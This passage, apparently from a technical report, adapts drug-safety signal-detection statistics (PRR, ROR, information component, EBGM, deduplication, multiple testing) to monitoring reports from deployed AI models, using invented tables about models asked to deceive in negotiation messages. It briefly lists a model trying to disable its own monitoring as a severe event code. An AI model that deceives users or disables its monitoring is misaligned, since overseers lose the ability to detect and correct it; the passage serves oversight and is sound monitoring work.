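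Ready-made groups can also fit poorly. *The Development and Use of Office of New Drugs Custom Medical Queries* explains that an FDA office needed terms from at least two MedDRA groups to cover abdominal pain, and that these groups also contained breath odour and hiccups. A sensible compromise for model reports would be to code each one as specifically as possible, count mainly at the level of categories such as "asked to deceive a third party", and build a few broader groups by hand for the most important problems.

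### Coding transcripts with a language model

There are too many transcripts for people to read all 100,000, so a language model will have to do most of the labelling. Clio, Anthropic's clustering tool, can help draft the categories (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024, *Clio*). A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the k-means algorithm groups summaries with similar numbers. Another model names the groups and arranges them in a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad headings to thousands of narrow ones. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations, the size of the invented log, would cost $48.81.

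Clio can find categories that nobody thought of, but a developer shouldn't use its clusters directly for regular counts. Tamkin and colleagues note that several clusters may describe the same behaviour, and that conversations vary continuously instead of falling into well-separated types. The borders between clusters are therefore partly arbitrary, and a count could rise only because a new run drew them differently. It would be safer to let Clio propose categories, have people merge and define them, and then have a model sort every report into those fixed categories.

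Clio's privacy protections also make rare problems harder to find, because it normally discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from Clio's output, gives a minimum of 50 chats as an example. The 12 deception reports would be too few to form their own cluster. Anthropic drops the limit when it uses Clio for safety work, and lets only a few authorised staff see the results. A developer that wants to find rare problems would need a similar arrangement. Even then, Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding isolated events, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

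The coder's mistakes matter as much as the categories. Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on about 19,500 synthetic conversations whose topics they knew, and it sorted 94% correctly under 20 headings. On a similar set about troubling subjects, with 18 headings, accuracy fell to 84%. They attribute part of the drop to overlapping headings, such as conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice, and part to the model's evasiveness about such material. Exits and complaints will often concern troubling conversations, so 84% is probably the better guide. The tests used models from 2024, and current ones should do better.

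Even a small error rate can greatly distort a ratio when the event is rare. Suppose the coder wrongly applies the deception code to 1% of the reports that shouldn't have it. That adds 990 false cases to the 1,000 real ones, but only about four of the false cases fall in the negotiation category. The category then has 16 deception reports against an expected eight, so the ratio of observed to expected reports falls from three to two.

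Errors can also make a task and a reason appear together more often than they should. When Tamkin and colleagues checked Clio's summaries by hand, 96% were accurate. The faulty ones mostly came from long conversations on several topics, where the model left out some of the user's requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones. If a developer takes both the task and the reason from such a summary, a single request to lie could determine both codes. One remedy is to code the task and the reason separately and instruct the task coder to ignore whether the request was proper.

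People should check a random sample of the codes, scoring troubling and ordinary conversations separately. Many of these checks can use summaries instead of transcripts. In a test on 5,000 conversations, summarising reduced the share with identifying details from about 10% to 1.5%. Whenever the developer switches to a new coding model, it should also recode some old reports to see whether the switch alone changes the counts.

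### The two-by-two table

Once each report has its codes, any pair of exposure and event fits into a table with four cells.

| Invented reports | With "asked to deceive a third party" | Without it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation messages | 12 (a) | 388 (b) | 400 |
| All other tasks | 988 (c) | 98,612 (d) | 99,600 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 (N) |

The table counts each report once, even when the report gives several reasons. This matters because reports often contain more than one pair. In Lopez and colleagues' study, experts assessed 215 drug reports that contained 1,562 drug-event pairs.

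All the usual measures come from these four numbers.

| Measure | Formula | Result for the invented data |
|---|---|---|
| Expected count | (a + b) × (a + c) ÷ N | 4.0 |
| Proportional reporting ratio (PRR) | [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)] | 3.0 |
| Reporting odds ratio (ROR) | (a × d) ÷ (b × c) | 3.1 |
| 95% interval for the ROR | exp[ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)] | 1.7 to 5.5 |
| Chi-squared with Yates correction, for an excess | N × (ad − bc − N/2)² ÷ [(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)] | 14.3 |

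The expected count is the number of reports the pair would have if task and reason were unrelated. Negotiation messages account for 400 of the 100,000 reports, or 0.4%, so the expected count is 0.4% of the 1,000 deception reports, which is four. *Multivariate generalized mixed-effects models for screening multiple adverse drug reactions* calls the observed count divided by the expected count the relative reporting ratio. Tamkin and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to AI logs to show which topics are unusually common in Spanish, Chinese or Japanese conversations.

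The PRR compares the share of reports citing deception in the negotiation category (12 of 400, or 3%) with the share in all other tasks (988 of 99,600, or 0.99%). The ROR compares the odds instead, which are the number of reports that cite deception against the number that don't. The odds are 12 to 388 in the negotiation category and 988 to 98,612 elsewhere.

The interval for the ROR runs from 1.7, which would be a modest excess, to 5.5, which would be alarming. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the 12 reports in the first cell, which contribute 96% of the sum under the square root, so another million reports about other tasks would barely narrow the interval.

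Chi-squared measures how far the table departs from what we would expect if task and reason were unrelated. The Yates correction, which subtracts N/2, makes the test more cautious when counts are small. A value above 3.84 should occur by chance about once in 20 tables. The approximation is rough when the expected count is as low as four, so it helps to calculate the probability directly. Twelve or more reports would occur by chance in roughly one in a thousand such tables. That is strong evidence if somebody had reason to suspect the pair, but much weaker if a computer picked it out of thousands.

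### The classic screening rule

Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, developed the PRR on the UK's database of voluntary drug reports. Their rule flags a pair when it has at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared of at least 4. The invented pair passes easily. With the same row and column totals, it would still pass with nine reports, but with eight its chi-squared would be too low, even though its PRR would still meet the threshold.

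The rule flagged 481 pairs between 1996 and 1998 when it was tried on the 15 newly marketed drugs with the most reports. On review, 70% were known side effects, 13% were probably due to the patient's underlying disease and 17% needed further investigation. The known side effects show that the rule can find real problems, but most alerts gave the reviewers nothing new to pursue. Many of a developer's first alerts will probably also reflect known behavior, such as exits over requests that the developer already knows its model refuses.

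The rule is still in use. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents*, a study of antibiotics in Japan's drug database, applies the three criteria and adds the Benjamini-Hochberg correction for testing many pairs at once. This correction is meant to limit the share of flagged pairs that are flukes.

An alternative is to flag a pair when the lower end of its interval is above 1. The invented pair would be flagged, since its lower end is 1.7. The European Medicines Agency prefers this to a minimum ratio such as 2, because a ratio based on few reports has a wide interval and is less likely to be flagged. It also advises against setting the threshold for the lower end above 1, since that would miss real but small increases in risk. To reduce false alarms, it recommends raising the minimum number of reports.

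### Choosing between PRR and ROR

*The reporting odds ratio and its advantages over the proportional reporting ratio* (2004) argues that the PRR has the same flaw as an old statistic that used death certificates to compare the share of deaths from one cause across groups. A group can have a high share of cancer deaths because few of its members die of anything else. The PRR therefore does not estimate relative risk, which is how many times more likely an event is with the drug than without it.

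The ROR can do so if an analyst treats the database as a case-control study, which compares people who have a condition with people who don't and checks how many in each group had taken the drug. Reports of other events serve as the comparison group, and the analyst can leave out events that would distort the comparison.

Waller, van Puijenbroek and colleagues (2004), in *The reporting odds ratio versus the proportional reporting ratio*, called the comparison "deuce", meaning a tie. Two of them, Waller and Evans, had helped to develop the PRR. Later European research also found little reason to prefer one measure. According to the summary in *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice*, analysts can choose a measure mainly for convenience, while the threshold determines how early alerts arrive and how much work they create.

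The two measures agree when the event is rare, as it is in the invented data. They would differ more often in a log with only a handful of event codes. Suppose 60% of complaints about one task concern inaccuracy, compared with 30% for other tasks (also invented figures). The PRR is then 2.0 and the ROR is 3.5. Both values are correct, but the two measures need different thresholds.

### Using the number of conversations

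The invented developer also knows how many conversations involved each task, so it can calculate rates. Negotiation messages produced 12 deception reports in 200,000 conversations, or 6 per 100,000. All other tasks produced 988 in 99.8 million, or 0.99 per 100,000. The rate ratio is 6.1, twice the PRR.

The two figures differ because negotiation conversations produce twice as many reports of every kind. One in 500 leads to a report, compared with about one in 1,000 elsewhere. The PRR looks only at how reports divide among the possible reasons, so this doubling cancels out. The general relation is:

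Rate ratio = PRR × (reports per conversation in the category ÷ reports per conversation elsewhere)

For the invented data, that is 3.02 × 2.00, or about 6.1.

The same comparison tests the argument for the ROR. An analyst who uses other reports as the comparison group is using them to estimate the relative number of conversations, which is unknown. The negotiation category has 388 other reports and the other tasks have 98,612, so the estimate is that the category has 0.39% as many conversations as the rest, but the true figure is 0.20%. Because this estimate is too high by a factor of almost two, the ROR underestimates the rate ratio by the same factor.

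The better measure depends on why the category produces twice as many reports. People who negotiate for a living may complain more readily, or the product they use may have a more prominent feedback button. In those cases, the extra reports reflect user habits or product design, and the PRR correctly removes them.

But the model may really be worse at negotiation in every respect, in which case the PRR understates the problem and the rate ratio is closer to what users experience. If every kind of failure were ten times as common in one category as elsewhere, all of its PRRs would be 1, so developers should also track the total number of reports per conversation in each category, which would reveal such a failure at once. A flood of unrelated complaints about negotiation would lower the PRR, an effect called masking, but would leave the rate ratio unchanged.

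The rate ratio depends on accurate denominators. Suppose that all the reports are exits, and that the model had the exit tool in every negotiation conversation but in only half of the others. The correct denominator for the other tasks is then 49.9 million, and the rate ratio falls to 3.0. The difference in tool availability had doubled the rate ratio, while the PRR was already correct.

The developer also has to sort ordinary conversations into the same task categories as the reports, preferably with the same coder. A random sample of one million of the 100 million conversations would contain about 2,000 negotiation tasks, enough to estimate the size of the category to within about 4%, and would cost roughly $500 at the rate Tamkin and colleagues calculated. Misclassification is a bigger risk than sampling error. If the coder wrongly puts one in every thousand other conversations into this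 small category, the denominator grows by half. If it also misclassifies reports at that rate, the rate ratio drops from 6.1 to about 4.4 and the PRR from 3.0 to 2.6.

When the two measures disagree, an investigator should find out why before choosing one. A high rate ratio with a PRR near 1 points to something that affects the whole category. A high PRR means one reason makes up an unusually large share of the category's reports, even if the category has few reports.

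### Removing duplicates

All of these calculations treat the 12 reports as separate evidence. But they could have come from three users, each of whom tried to get help with the same lie in four conversations. Counting each user once leaves the category with three deception reports out of 391 in total. The expected count is then about 3.9 and the PRR is 0.8, so the excess disappears. Ensign and colleagues found such repetition in WildChat, where 728 nearly identical conversations about fish probably came from one user.

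Duplicates can also hide an excess. Suppose one user of another task had filed 728 extra reports in the invented log, all coded as deception. The expected count for negotiation messages would rise from 4 to 6.9, and the PRR would fall to 1.8, below Evans and colleagues' threshold. Janiczak, Tanveer and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Duplicate Adverse Event Reports Characteristics*, call such missed signals the more insidious effect of duplication.

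In drug safety, duplicates are multiple reports of the same event in the same patient. Four attempts by one user don't quite fit this definition because they are four real conversations, and all of them belong in a count of how often the problem occurs. But they are weak evidence that the problem is widespread, so for screening, a developer could count each user once for each pair of exposure and event. The developer would have to apply this rule to the whole table, because users doing other tasks repeat themselves too.

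A developer can find the easiest duplicates by their conversation numbers in the log. Matching by account is less reliable because one person can have several accounts. Tamkin and colleagues describe a large cluster in which many accounts used an identical, complex prompt for sexually explicit role-play, and Anthropic concluded that the accounts were coordinated. A developer has to compare the text to find such cases.

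Regulators' experience suggests that identifying duplicates will be difficult. Estimates of how many drug reports are duplicates vary widely. *Navigating duplication in pharmacovigilance databases* reports a figure of 2.5% for VigiBase reports from 2000 to 2010, and 11% for those taken from published literature. Janiczak and colleagues examined 2,297 FDA reports from 12 safety reviews by hand and found that 39% were duplicates, though the share in individual reviews ranged from zero to 94%. Only 16% of the sets of duplicates agreed on all seven details they compared, which included age, sex and suspected drug. The coded events agreed in only 29% of the sets.

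The written accounts were more alike. With one threshold for text similarity, Janiczak and colleagues caught 96% of duplicates and wrongly matched 6% of unrelated pairs. But when they compared only reports from the same safety review, a slightly stricter threshold caught 92% and wrongly matched 30%. Reports from the same review are harder to tell apart because they describe the same drug and the same problem. A developer checking the reports behind an alert would have the same difficulty, since those reports would all concern the same task and the same reason.

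*A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a more careful way to find duplicate reports in VigiBase. The method gives a pair of reports more points for sharing a rare drug than for sharing a common one such as paracetamol, and deducts points for mismatches. Of the pairs it flagged, 92% of those for vaccines were true duplicates, but only 54% of those for other drugs were. It found between 40% and 86% of known drug duplicates, depending on the test set.

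Removing too many suspected duplicates can be as harmful as removing too few. The previous version of the method would have deleted about 5,700 of one African country's 19,042 reports, yet a doctor who checked 15 of the flagged pairs found no true duplicates. The new version would delete 286. Barrett and colleagues explain that vaccination campaigns produce many similar reports because they treat similar people on similar dates. A prompt that spreads on social media could likewise produce many similar entries in a model's log that come from different users and so aren't duplicates.

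A developer can merge reports with the same conversation number automatically, but a person should examine near-identical reports from different accounts before anyone deletes them. The merged record should keep the details of each report. Lopez and colleagues kept the most recent or most complete version of each report, but Janiczak and colleagues know of no published research on which version to keep. Business accounts need a separate rule, because one account may represent thousands of people, and counting it once could hide a real excess of reports.

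## Shrinking unreliable ratios from rare cases

The invented developer's log also has a task category for translating recipes, with 20 reports. Across all tasks, 100 reports have the code "dangerous medical advice". If the task made no difference, about 0.02 recipe reports would have that code. One does, which is 50 times the expected number. Deception in negotiation messages has 12 reports against an expected four, a ratio of only three. An analyst who sorted the pairs by ratio would therefore reach the single recipe report long before the 12 about deception.

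Chance alone produces many such ratios. Suppose the log has 1,000 task categories and 200 event codes, which make 200,000 pairs. Suppose also that half of those pairs have an expected count of 0.02. Even if tasks and event codes were unrelated, about 2,000 of these pairs would contain at least one report, and each would have a ratio of 50 or more. Drug databases have the same problem on a larger scale. William DuMouchel's *Bayesian data mining in large frequency tables* (1999), which searched an FDA database, deals with tables of millions of cells, most holding a zero or a one.

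Evans and colleagues' minimum of three reports removes nearly all of the 2,000 flukes, but it is crude. A pair with three reports against an expected 0.5 passes with a ratio of about six, although chance alone produces three or more reports in about one in 70 pairs with that expected count. Shrinkage instead pulls every ratio towards one, strongly when there is little evidence and barely when there is plenty.

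### Adding half a report

Bate, Lindquist and Edwards introduced the information component (IC) for the World Health Organization's database of adverse drug reaction reports in *A Bayesian neural network method for adverse drug reaction signal generation* (1998). *Bayesian confidence propagation neural network* (2007) reports that the method had been in routine use there since 1998 and had detected the link between the epilepsy drug topiramate and glaucoma before it was established.

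The original calculation was fairly elaborate. Norén, Hopstadius and Bate later published a simpler version that needs only the observed and expected counts, and Gauffin (2025), in *Package {pvda}*, provides free software for it:

IC = log₂[(observed + 0.5) ÷ (expected + 0.5)]

The logarithm has base two, so an IC of zero means no excess, one means twice the expected number of reports, and two means four times. The added halves hardly change a ratio of 300 reports to 100 expected, but they shrink the ratio for one report against 0.02 expected from 50 to about 2.9 (1.5 divided by 0.52).

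The IC also needs a lower bound, the bottom of its 95% interval. *A systemic pharmacovigilance assessment of ophthalmic atropine*, a study of eye drops, gives a formula that works on a pocket calculator:

Lower bound ≈ IC − 3.3 ÷ √(observed + 0.5) − 2 ÷ (observed + 0.5)^1.5

A pair triggers an alert when the lower bound is above zero. For the 12 deception reports, the IC is log₂(12.5 ÷ 4.5), or 1.47. The formula subtracts 0.93 and 0.05, which leaves a lower bound of about 0.50, so the pair triggers an alert. For the recipe report, the IC is log₂(1.5 ÷ 0.52), or 1.53. The formula subtracts 2.69 and 1.09, which leaves a lower bound of about −2.3, so the pair doesn't trigger an alert.

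Adding half a report lowered the single report's ratio from 50 to 2.9, but the deception ratio is now 2.8, so the single report still has the slightly higher IC. A developer who ranks pairs by IC would still put the fluke first, and should rank them by the lower bound instead.

*The role of antipsychotics and other drugs on the development and progression*, which applies the same formula to combinations of drugs, explains that one half was chosen because it is large enough to stop one or two reports from raising a flag. CRAN's *Disproportionality analysis*, a guide to Gauffin's software, calls this a built-in "rule of 3". Gauffin writes that the count must exceed three, but by the software's formula three reports are enough if the expected count is below about 0.34, and two are never enough. With an expected count of four, as for deception, raising a flag with the IC takes ten reports, one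 more than under Evans and colleagues' rule.

### A prior for the ratio

DuMouchel's method is a more flexible version of the same idea. The analyst wants to know each pair's true ratio, λ. If the expected count is E, the observed count should vary by chance around λ × E, following the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events.

Before looking at a pair's count, the analyst states which values of λ are plausible. This statement is called a prior, and DuMouchel used the gamma distribution for it because the arithmetic is then very simple. A gamma distribution has two settings, a shape and a rate, and its mean is the shape divided by the rate. A prior with shape 2 and rate 2 therefore has a mean of one, or no excess. After seeing the data, the analyst adds the observed count to the shape and the expected count to the rate:

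Estimated ratio = (observed + 2) ÷ (expected + 2)

The prior acts like two earlier reports where two were expected. The deception pair gets (12 + 2) ÷ (4 + 2), or 2.33, and the recipe pair gets (1 + 2) ÷ (0.02 + 2), or 1.49. This prior sensibly ranks the deception pair above the recipe pair, which the IC's point estimate did not.

The result is also a weighted average of the raw ratio and 1. The raw ratio's weight is E ÷ (E + 2), where E is the expected count. That weight is 67% for deception and 1% for the recipe report. A ratio of 50 can therefore be almost worthless when the expected count is tiny.

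The IC adds 0.5 to both the observed and expected counts, which corresponds to a gamma prior with shape and rate 0.5. This prior is weaker than one that uses 2. In *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining*, Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty (2026) apply it to one report where 0.01 were expected, and the ratio falls from 100 to 2.94. The formula doesn't determine whether 0.5 or 2 is better, so DuMouchel estimated the prior from the database itself.

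### Fitting the prior to the whole table

A single gamma distribution describes a reporting database poorly, because most pairs are unremarkable and a few have large excesses. DuMouchel therefore mixed two gamma distributions, one for each group. The mixture has five parameters: a shape and a rate for each distribution, and the share of pairs that belong to the first.

A computer searches for the five settings that make all the counts in the table, taken together, most probable. Statisticians call this empirical Bayes because the prior comes from the data.

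For each pair, the computer then adds the observed count to both shapes and the expected count to both rates, as before. It also updates the probability that the pair belongs to each part, based on how well that part predicted the count.

Suppose the fit to the invented log puts 95% of pairs in an ordinary part with shape 10 and rate 10, where ratios are mostly between 0.5 and 1.7. The other 5% are in an unusual part with shape 2 and rate 0.5, where the mean ratio is four. A count of exactly 12, where four were expected, is 13 times as probable in the unusual part as in the ordinary part. This raises the probability that the deception pair is unusual from 5% to 41%. For the recipe report, the factor is only 3.6, and the probability rises to 16%.

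The final score is the empirical Bayes geometric mean, or EBGM. *Advances in Ontology-Based Mining of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2025) sets out the calculation, which averages the logarithm of λ over everything the updated mixture allows and then converts the result back to a ratio:

EBGM = exp{q[ψ(α₁ + n) − ln(β₁ + E)] + (1 − q)[ψ(α₂ + n) − ln(β₂ + E)]}

Here n is the observed count, q is the updated probability of the ordinary part, the αs and βs are the fitted shape and rate parameters, and ψ is the digamma function, which any statistics package provides. λ exceeds EB05 with 95% probability, so EB05 is a cautious lower bound.

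| Measure (invented data) | Deception in negotiation messages | Dangerous advice in recipe translation |
|---|---|---|
| Observed and expected reports | 12 and 4 | 1 and 0.02 |
| Raw ratio | 3.0 | 50 |
| IC, with lower bound | 1.47 (0.50) | 1.53 (−2.3) |
| Estimate with one gamma prior | 2.33 | 1.49 |
| EBGM, with EB05 | 2.0 (1.1) | 1.3 (0.6) |

The FDA routinely uses EBGM for drugs, foods and dietary supplements. In a plot in its white paper on data mining, a pair with one report and a raw ratio of 10,000 shrinks to an EBGM close to one. To reach an EBGM above five, a pair needed a raw ratio of about 10,000 with two reports, about 100 with ten reports and about 10 with 20 reports.

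A common cut-off is an EB05 above two. The deception pair falls well short of that, and it would miss the cut-off even without shrinkage, because the equivalent lower limit for 12 reports against an expected four is only 1.7. Under the invented prior, the pair would need 17 reports to pass.

*Real world pharmacovigilance study of FDA adverse event reporting system events*, an analysis of an inhaler, accepts a pair only if its ROR has a lower limit above one, it meets Evans and colleagues' rule, its IC has a lower bound above zero and its EB05 is above two. The deception pair passes the first three tests and fails the last. All four methods use the same counts, so they aren't independent checks, and in a case like this the strictest cut-off decides the result. A developer could get much the same effect more simply by using one method and raising its threshold. If reviewers have time to spare,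 an EB05 above one would be a reasonable starting threshold, and the deception pair would then trigger an alert.

Cut-offs also discard information. Tan and colleagues compare two pairs with an estimated ratio of 1.5, one with an interval from 1.05 to 4.95 and the other from 1.45 to 1.65. Both count as alerts, but the first might be a large excess, while the second is almost certainly a modest one. The reviewers' list should show each estimate with its interval.

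### What a prior would learn from a model's log

DuMouchel's method is not specific to medicine. *openEBGM* is a free implementation that its developers describe as suitable for any database in which two things occur together. But a model's log probably differs from a drug database in ways that would affect the prior.

In drug data, most pairs of drug and side effect are unrelated, so the fitted prior is concentrated near one. Tasks and reasons for reports are more closely related. Requests for pictures will produce exits coded "cannot make pictures", and requests for malware will produce objections about malware. If 30% of the pairs in the invented log belonged to the unusual part, instead of 5%, the EBGM for the recipe report would rise from 1.3 to 2.7. The fitted prior would correctly reflect that large ratios are common in this log, but hundreds of associations that everybody already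 knew about would then cause a fluke to be shrunk less.

One remedy is to list the obvious pairs and leave them out of the fit. The developer should still count them, because a sudden increase in a known problem can matter.

Impossible pairs cause the opposite problem. A product without an exit tool can't produce exits, just as a drug taken by mouth can't cause a reaction at an injection site. Tan and colleagues point out that the two-part mixture doesn't account for large numbers of such zeros, and they recommend checking for them before using the mixture. A developer knows which products have which tools, so it can delete the impossible cells. Where it can't tell an impossible pair from one that nobody has reported yet, it could add a third part to the mixture for ratios near zero.

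Exits, objections and complaints should each have their own fitted prior, because a typical ratio in one log is a poor guide to a typical ratio in another. A developer with only a few hundred pairs may not have enough data to fit five settings reliably, and the IC would be safer because its prior is fixed. It is also sensible to keep a fitted prior unchanged for some months, because refitting it every night can change a pair's score even when nobody has filed a new report about it.

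### Pooling related tasks

Shrinking towards one assumes that a new pair is probably unremarkable, but sometimes the developer has reason to expect otherwise. When negotiation messages are split into 20 industries, with 0.2 deception reports expected in each, the prior with shape and rate 2 gives an industry with one report an estimated ratio of 1.4. But the 20 industries together have 12 reports against an expected four, which is evidence about the ratio in each of them.

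A hierarchical model accounts for this by estimating a typical ratio for the group and pulling each member's ratio towards it. With a prior centred on three (shape 6, rate 2), the estimate for this industry becomes 3.2, and an industry with no deception reports gets 2.7. This adjustment is right if the model misbehaves in negotiations generally, but wrong if the problem is confined to a single industry.

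Researchers who test AI models already use this technique. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) simulates two models that take three tests, one of which has few questions. A standard resampling method gave an interval from −5.9 to about +1 percentage points, which included zero, so the method missed a real difference between the models. A hierarchical model reduces the noise from the small test.

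Haguinet, Painter and colleagues (2025) tried pooling on drug reports in *Semantic Similarity-Informed Bayesian Borrowing for Quantitative Signal Detection of Adverse Events*. MedDRA, the regulators' dictionary of side effects, often puts similar terms far apart, such as swelling of the eyelid and swelling around the eye, so they gave each pair of terms a similarity score between zero and one. They built the prior for each side effect from the ICs of similar side effects of the same drug, giving more weight to closer terms and more precise estimates. They then mixed in a vague prior centred on no excess, which dominates when the reports for a term conflict with those for similar terms.

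They tested this on 69 drugs that the FDA approved in 2015 and 2016, and measured the share of side effects each method flagged before the FDA added them to the drug's label. The plain IC flagged 50.1%, pooling within MedDRA's official groups flagged 55.6%, and pooling by similarity flagged 57.0%.

Pooling by similarity also flagged more harmless pairs than the plain IC did, and the share of alerts that were correct fell from 16.1% to 14.5%. Haguinet and colleagues report that pooling found side effects about five months earlier on average. That average treats any side effect a method missed as if the method had found it in early 2020, so it partly reflects the extra side effects that pooling found. When both methods found a side effect, they found it in the same quarter 70% of the time.

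Their examples show why the choice of neighbours matters. For one drug, pooling by similarity flagged mouth ulcers about two and a half years before the plain IC. For another, the official group containing meningitis also contained pneumonia and the common cold, which diluted the excess, much as the broad business-writing category did for negotiation messages. A developer could calculate how similar tasks are from the lists of numbers that Clio produces from conversation summaries, but would have to test whether similar tasks produce similar problems.

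### Pooling successive model versions

A new model version starts with no log entries, even if its predecessor has many. The developer can use the old version's result as the prior for the new one, at full or reduced weight. Suppose the old version had the 12 deception reports, and that we would expect one such report from the new version by now if task and reason were unrelated. The table gives the estimated ratio and, in brackets, the lower end of its 95% interval.

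| How much the old version's record counts (invented data) | New version has 3 reports | New version has no reports |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1.7 (0.5) | 0.7 (0.1) |
| Half | 2.5 (1.2) | 1.8 (0.7) |
| Fully | 2.4 (1.4) | 2.0 (1.1) |

Three reports about the new version are enough to raise an alert if the previous version's record counts at half or full weight, but not if that record is ignored. At full weight, however, the new version raises an alert even with no reports, because the previous version's 12 reports outweigh the new version's entire record. Half weight avoids that here, and a developer could also require at least one report from the new version. The old record should be discounted more heavily when the new version has had substantially different training.

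Pooling can't replace missing comparisons. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), which compares AI models across nine benchmarks, warns that a hierarchical prior produces estimates even when no shared tests connect the models, but that the data then contribute nothing to the comparison. If people used the old version only for programming and use the new one only for conversation, the estimated difference between the versions comes from the developer's assumptions.

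Shrinkage also doesn't correct for reports that are not independent. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives an example with 20 tasks, each run 20 times. Treating all 400 runs as separate tasks gives the right average but a margin of error that is 2.9 times too small. Reports by one model version can be dependent in the same way. If the 12 deception reports reflected only four quirks, with three reports each, the evidence would be closer to four reports against an expected 1.3, and the lower bound of the IC would fall from 0.50 to about −0.5.

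The IC and EBGM can miss problems in a model version that accounts for a large share of reports. The FDA notes that the expected count in both measures includes the product's own reports, whereas the PRR compares a product only with the others. This hardly matters for a drug with a tiny share of the database. But if one model version accounts for 80% of all reports, no event can exceed 1.25 times its expected count for that version, even if every report of the event comes from it. An EB05 above two is then almost impossible. For any exposure with a large share of the reports, a developer should use the PRR or compare the version directly with its predecessor.

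The developer can use the variant of the IC for drug combinations to find out whether a new version is worse at a particular task. The observed count is the number of reports with a given version, task and reason, and the expected count is the number that the version and task would produce if neither made the other worse.

*Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice* reports that, in European research on drug reports, separate analyses by age and country worked better than stratification, which combines the subgroups into one adjusted figure. This suggests analyzing each product or user group separately, which would reveal an excess that exists in only one of them but require more tests.

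### Testing thousands of pairs at once

The more pairs a log contains, the more high ratios will appear by chance. When four reports are expected, twelve occur by chance in about one pair in 1,000, so a log with 5,000 such pairs should contain about five with twelve reports. Negotiation messages alone have 200 event codes, and the probability that at least one of them looks as extreme as the deception pair by chance could be as high as one in six. Scotti, Romio and colleagues (2015), in *Should methods of correction for multiple comparisons be applied in pharmacovigilance?*, call the large number of associations under investigation a common limitation of reporting databases.

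Shrinkage reduces the problem. Suppose 50,000 pairs in the invented log have an expected count of 0.5 and no real excess. Evans and colleagues' rule would flag about 720 of them because it requires only three reports, while the IC requires four and would flag about 90.

Ninety false alerts may be tolerable, but a developer using the IC can't choose that number. Tan and colleagues explain that the IC assesses each pair without accounting for how much the ratios vary across the table, so it may fail to limit the share of alerts that are false. They make a similar criticism of the PRR and ROR.

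A fitted mixture addresses the problem more directly by giving each pair a probability of belonging to the unusual part. For the deception pair, this probability is 41%, so if an analyst flagged 100 pairs with that probability, about 59 should be ordinary. The analyst can rank all pairs by this probability and stop when the expected share of ordinary pairs on the list reaches an agreed limit, such as 20%. The calculation depends on the fitted prior, so it would be misleading if obvious or impossible pairs distorted that prior.

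Another approach uses simulation and needs no prior. For each task, a computer scores every event by how much better a real excess explains its count than chance does, and records the highest score. It then distributes the task's reports among the events at random, in proportion to how common each event is in the whole log, and records the new highest score. After 10,000 rounds, the developer knows how often chance alone produces a score as high as the real one. For negotiation messages, this means distributing 400 reports among 200 codes, which takes very little computing time. Tan and colleagues describe several versions of this test, including one for a whole class of drugs, which a developer could apply to a family of related tasks.

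### How the methods compare

Simple ratios generally produce more alerts than shrunk ones. *Mining Patients' Narratives in Social Media for Pharmacovigilance* applied the PRR, the ROR, the IC and the gamma-Poisson model to patients' online posts, which are more like user complaints than doctors' reports are. The PRR and the ROR, the two simple ratios, flagged more pairs. The study did not aim to test which alerts were correct, so it doesn't show whether the extra alerts were real problems or due to chance.

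Flexible priors seem to help more with measuring problems than with finding them. Tan and colleagues summarise simulations in which these priors estimated the size of an excess better than traditional ones, but performed about as well at deciding which pairs to flag. They are therefore worth using mainly if a developer wants to rank problems by size.

Machine learning did better than the traditional methods in nine of the 12 studies reviewed in *Comparative Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Methods*, a May 2026 conference abstract by Duru, Ezeja and colleagues. Machine learning found 43% to 100% of the known side effects, compared with 18% to 75% for the traditional methods. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect ranking, it scored 0.52 to 1.0, compared with 0.46 to 0.69. In one study, it detected four of five side effects in the first year, while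 the traditional methods detected none.

These ranges overlap and come from different databases, and a result based on five side effects could easily change with a sixth. Duru and colleagues also note that machine learning benefited from information other than the disproportionality scores, so the comparison partly reflects how much data each method had. *Methods for drug safety signal detection* (Coste, 2022) reviewed methods for routine health records and found none that was best in every study and for every drug.

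These systems learn from drugs whose side effects are already known, but developers have no comparable list of confirmed problems for model exits. A developer could start with the IC, record what reviewers conclude about each alert, and train a classifier once it has several hundred verdicts.

### A separate rule for severe events

Any method that discounts single reports will also discount the first report of a catastrophe. The recipe report might be a coding error, or the model might have told someone with a nut allergy that a dish containing almonds was safe. The counts, the IC and the EBGM are the same in both cases.

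Waiting for more reports can take a long time. Suppose the expected count for a severe event rises by 0.02 a month and the true rate is ten times as high. The IC's lower bound could not rise above zero before the third report, which would arrive after about 15 months on average. Lowering the threshold for all pairs would bring back the 2,000 flukes.

A better solution is for a person to review every report of a severe event within a day, whatever its ratio. The developer would draw up a short list of severe event codes in advance, such as encouragement of suicide, help with weapons that could kill many people, or an attempt by the model to disable its own monitoring. Reports with these codes would also stay in the ordinary counts, because severe events can become disproportionately common too. Williams and Scurrell similarly propose ranking severity above the number of incidents.

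The list has to be short because the language model that codes the reports makes mistakes. If 50 of the 100,000 reports are severe and the model wrongly codes 1% of the others as severe, reviewers will receive about 1,000 false cases along with the 50 real ones. A second model could check each case first. If it dismissed 90% of the false cases and 4% of the real ones, reviewers would have about 150 transcripts to read instead of 1,050, but they would never see two of the severe cases. For the most serious codes, it is probably worth having people read every case.

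## Testing for problems as reports arrive

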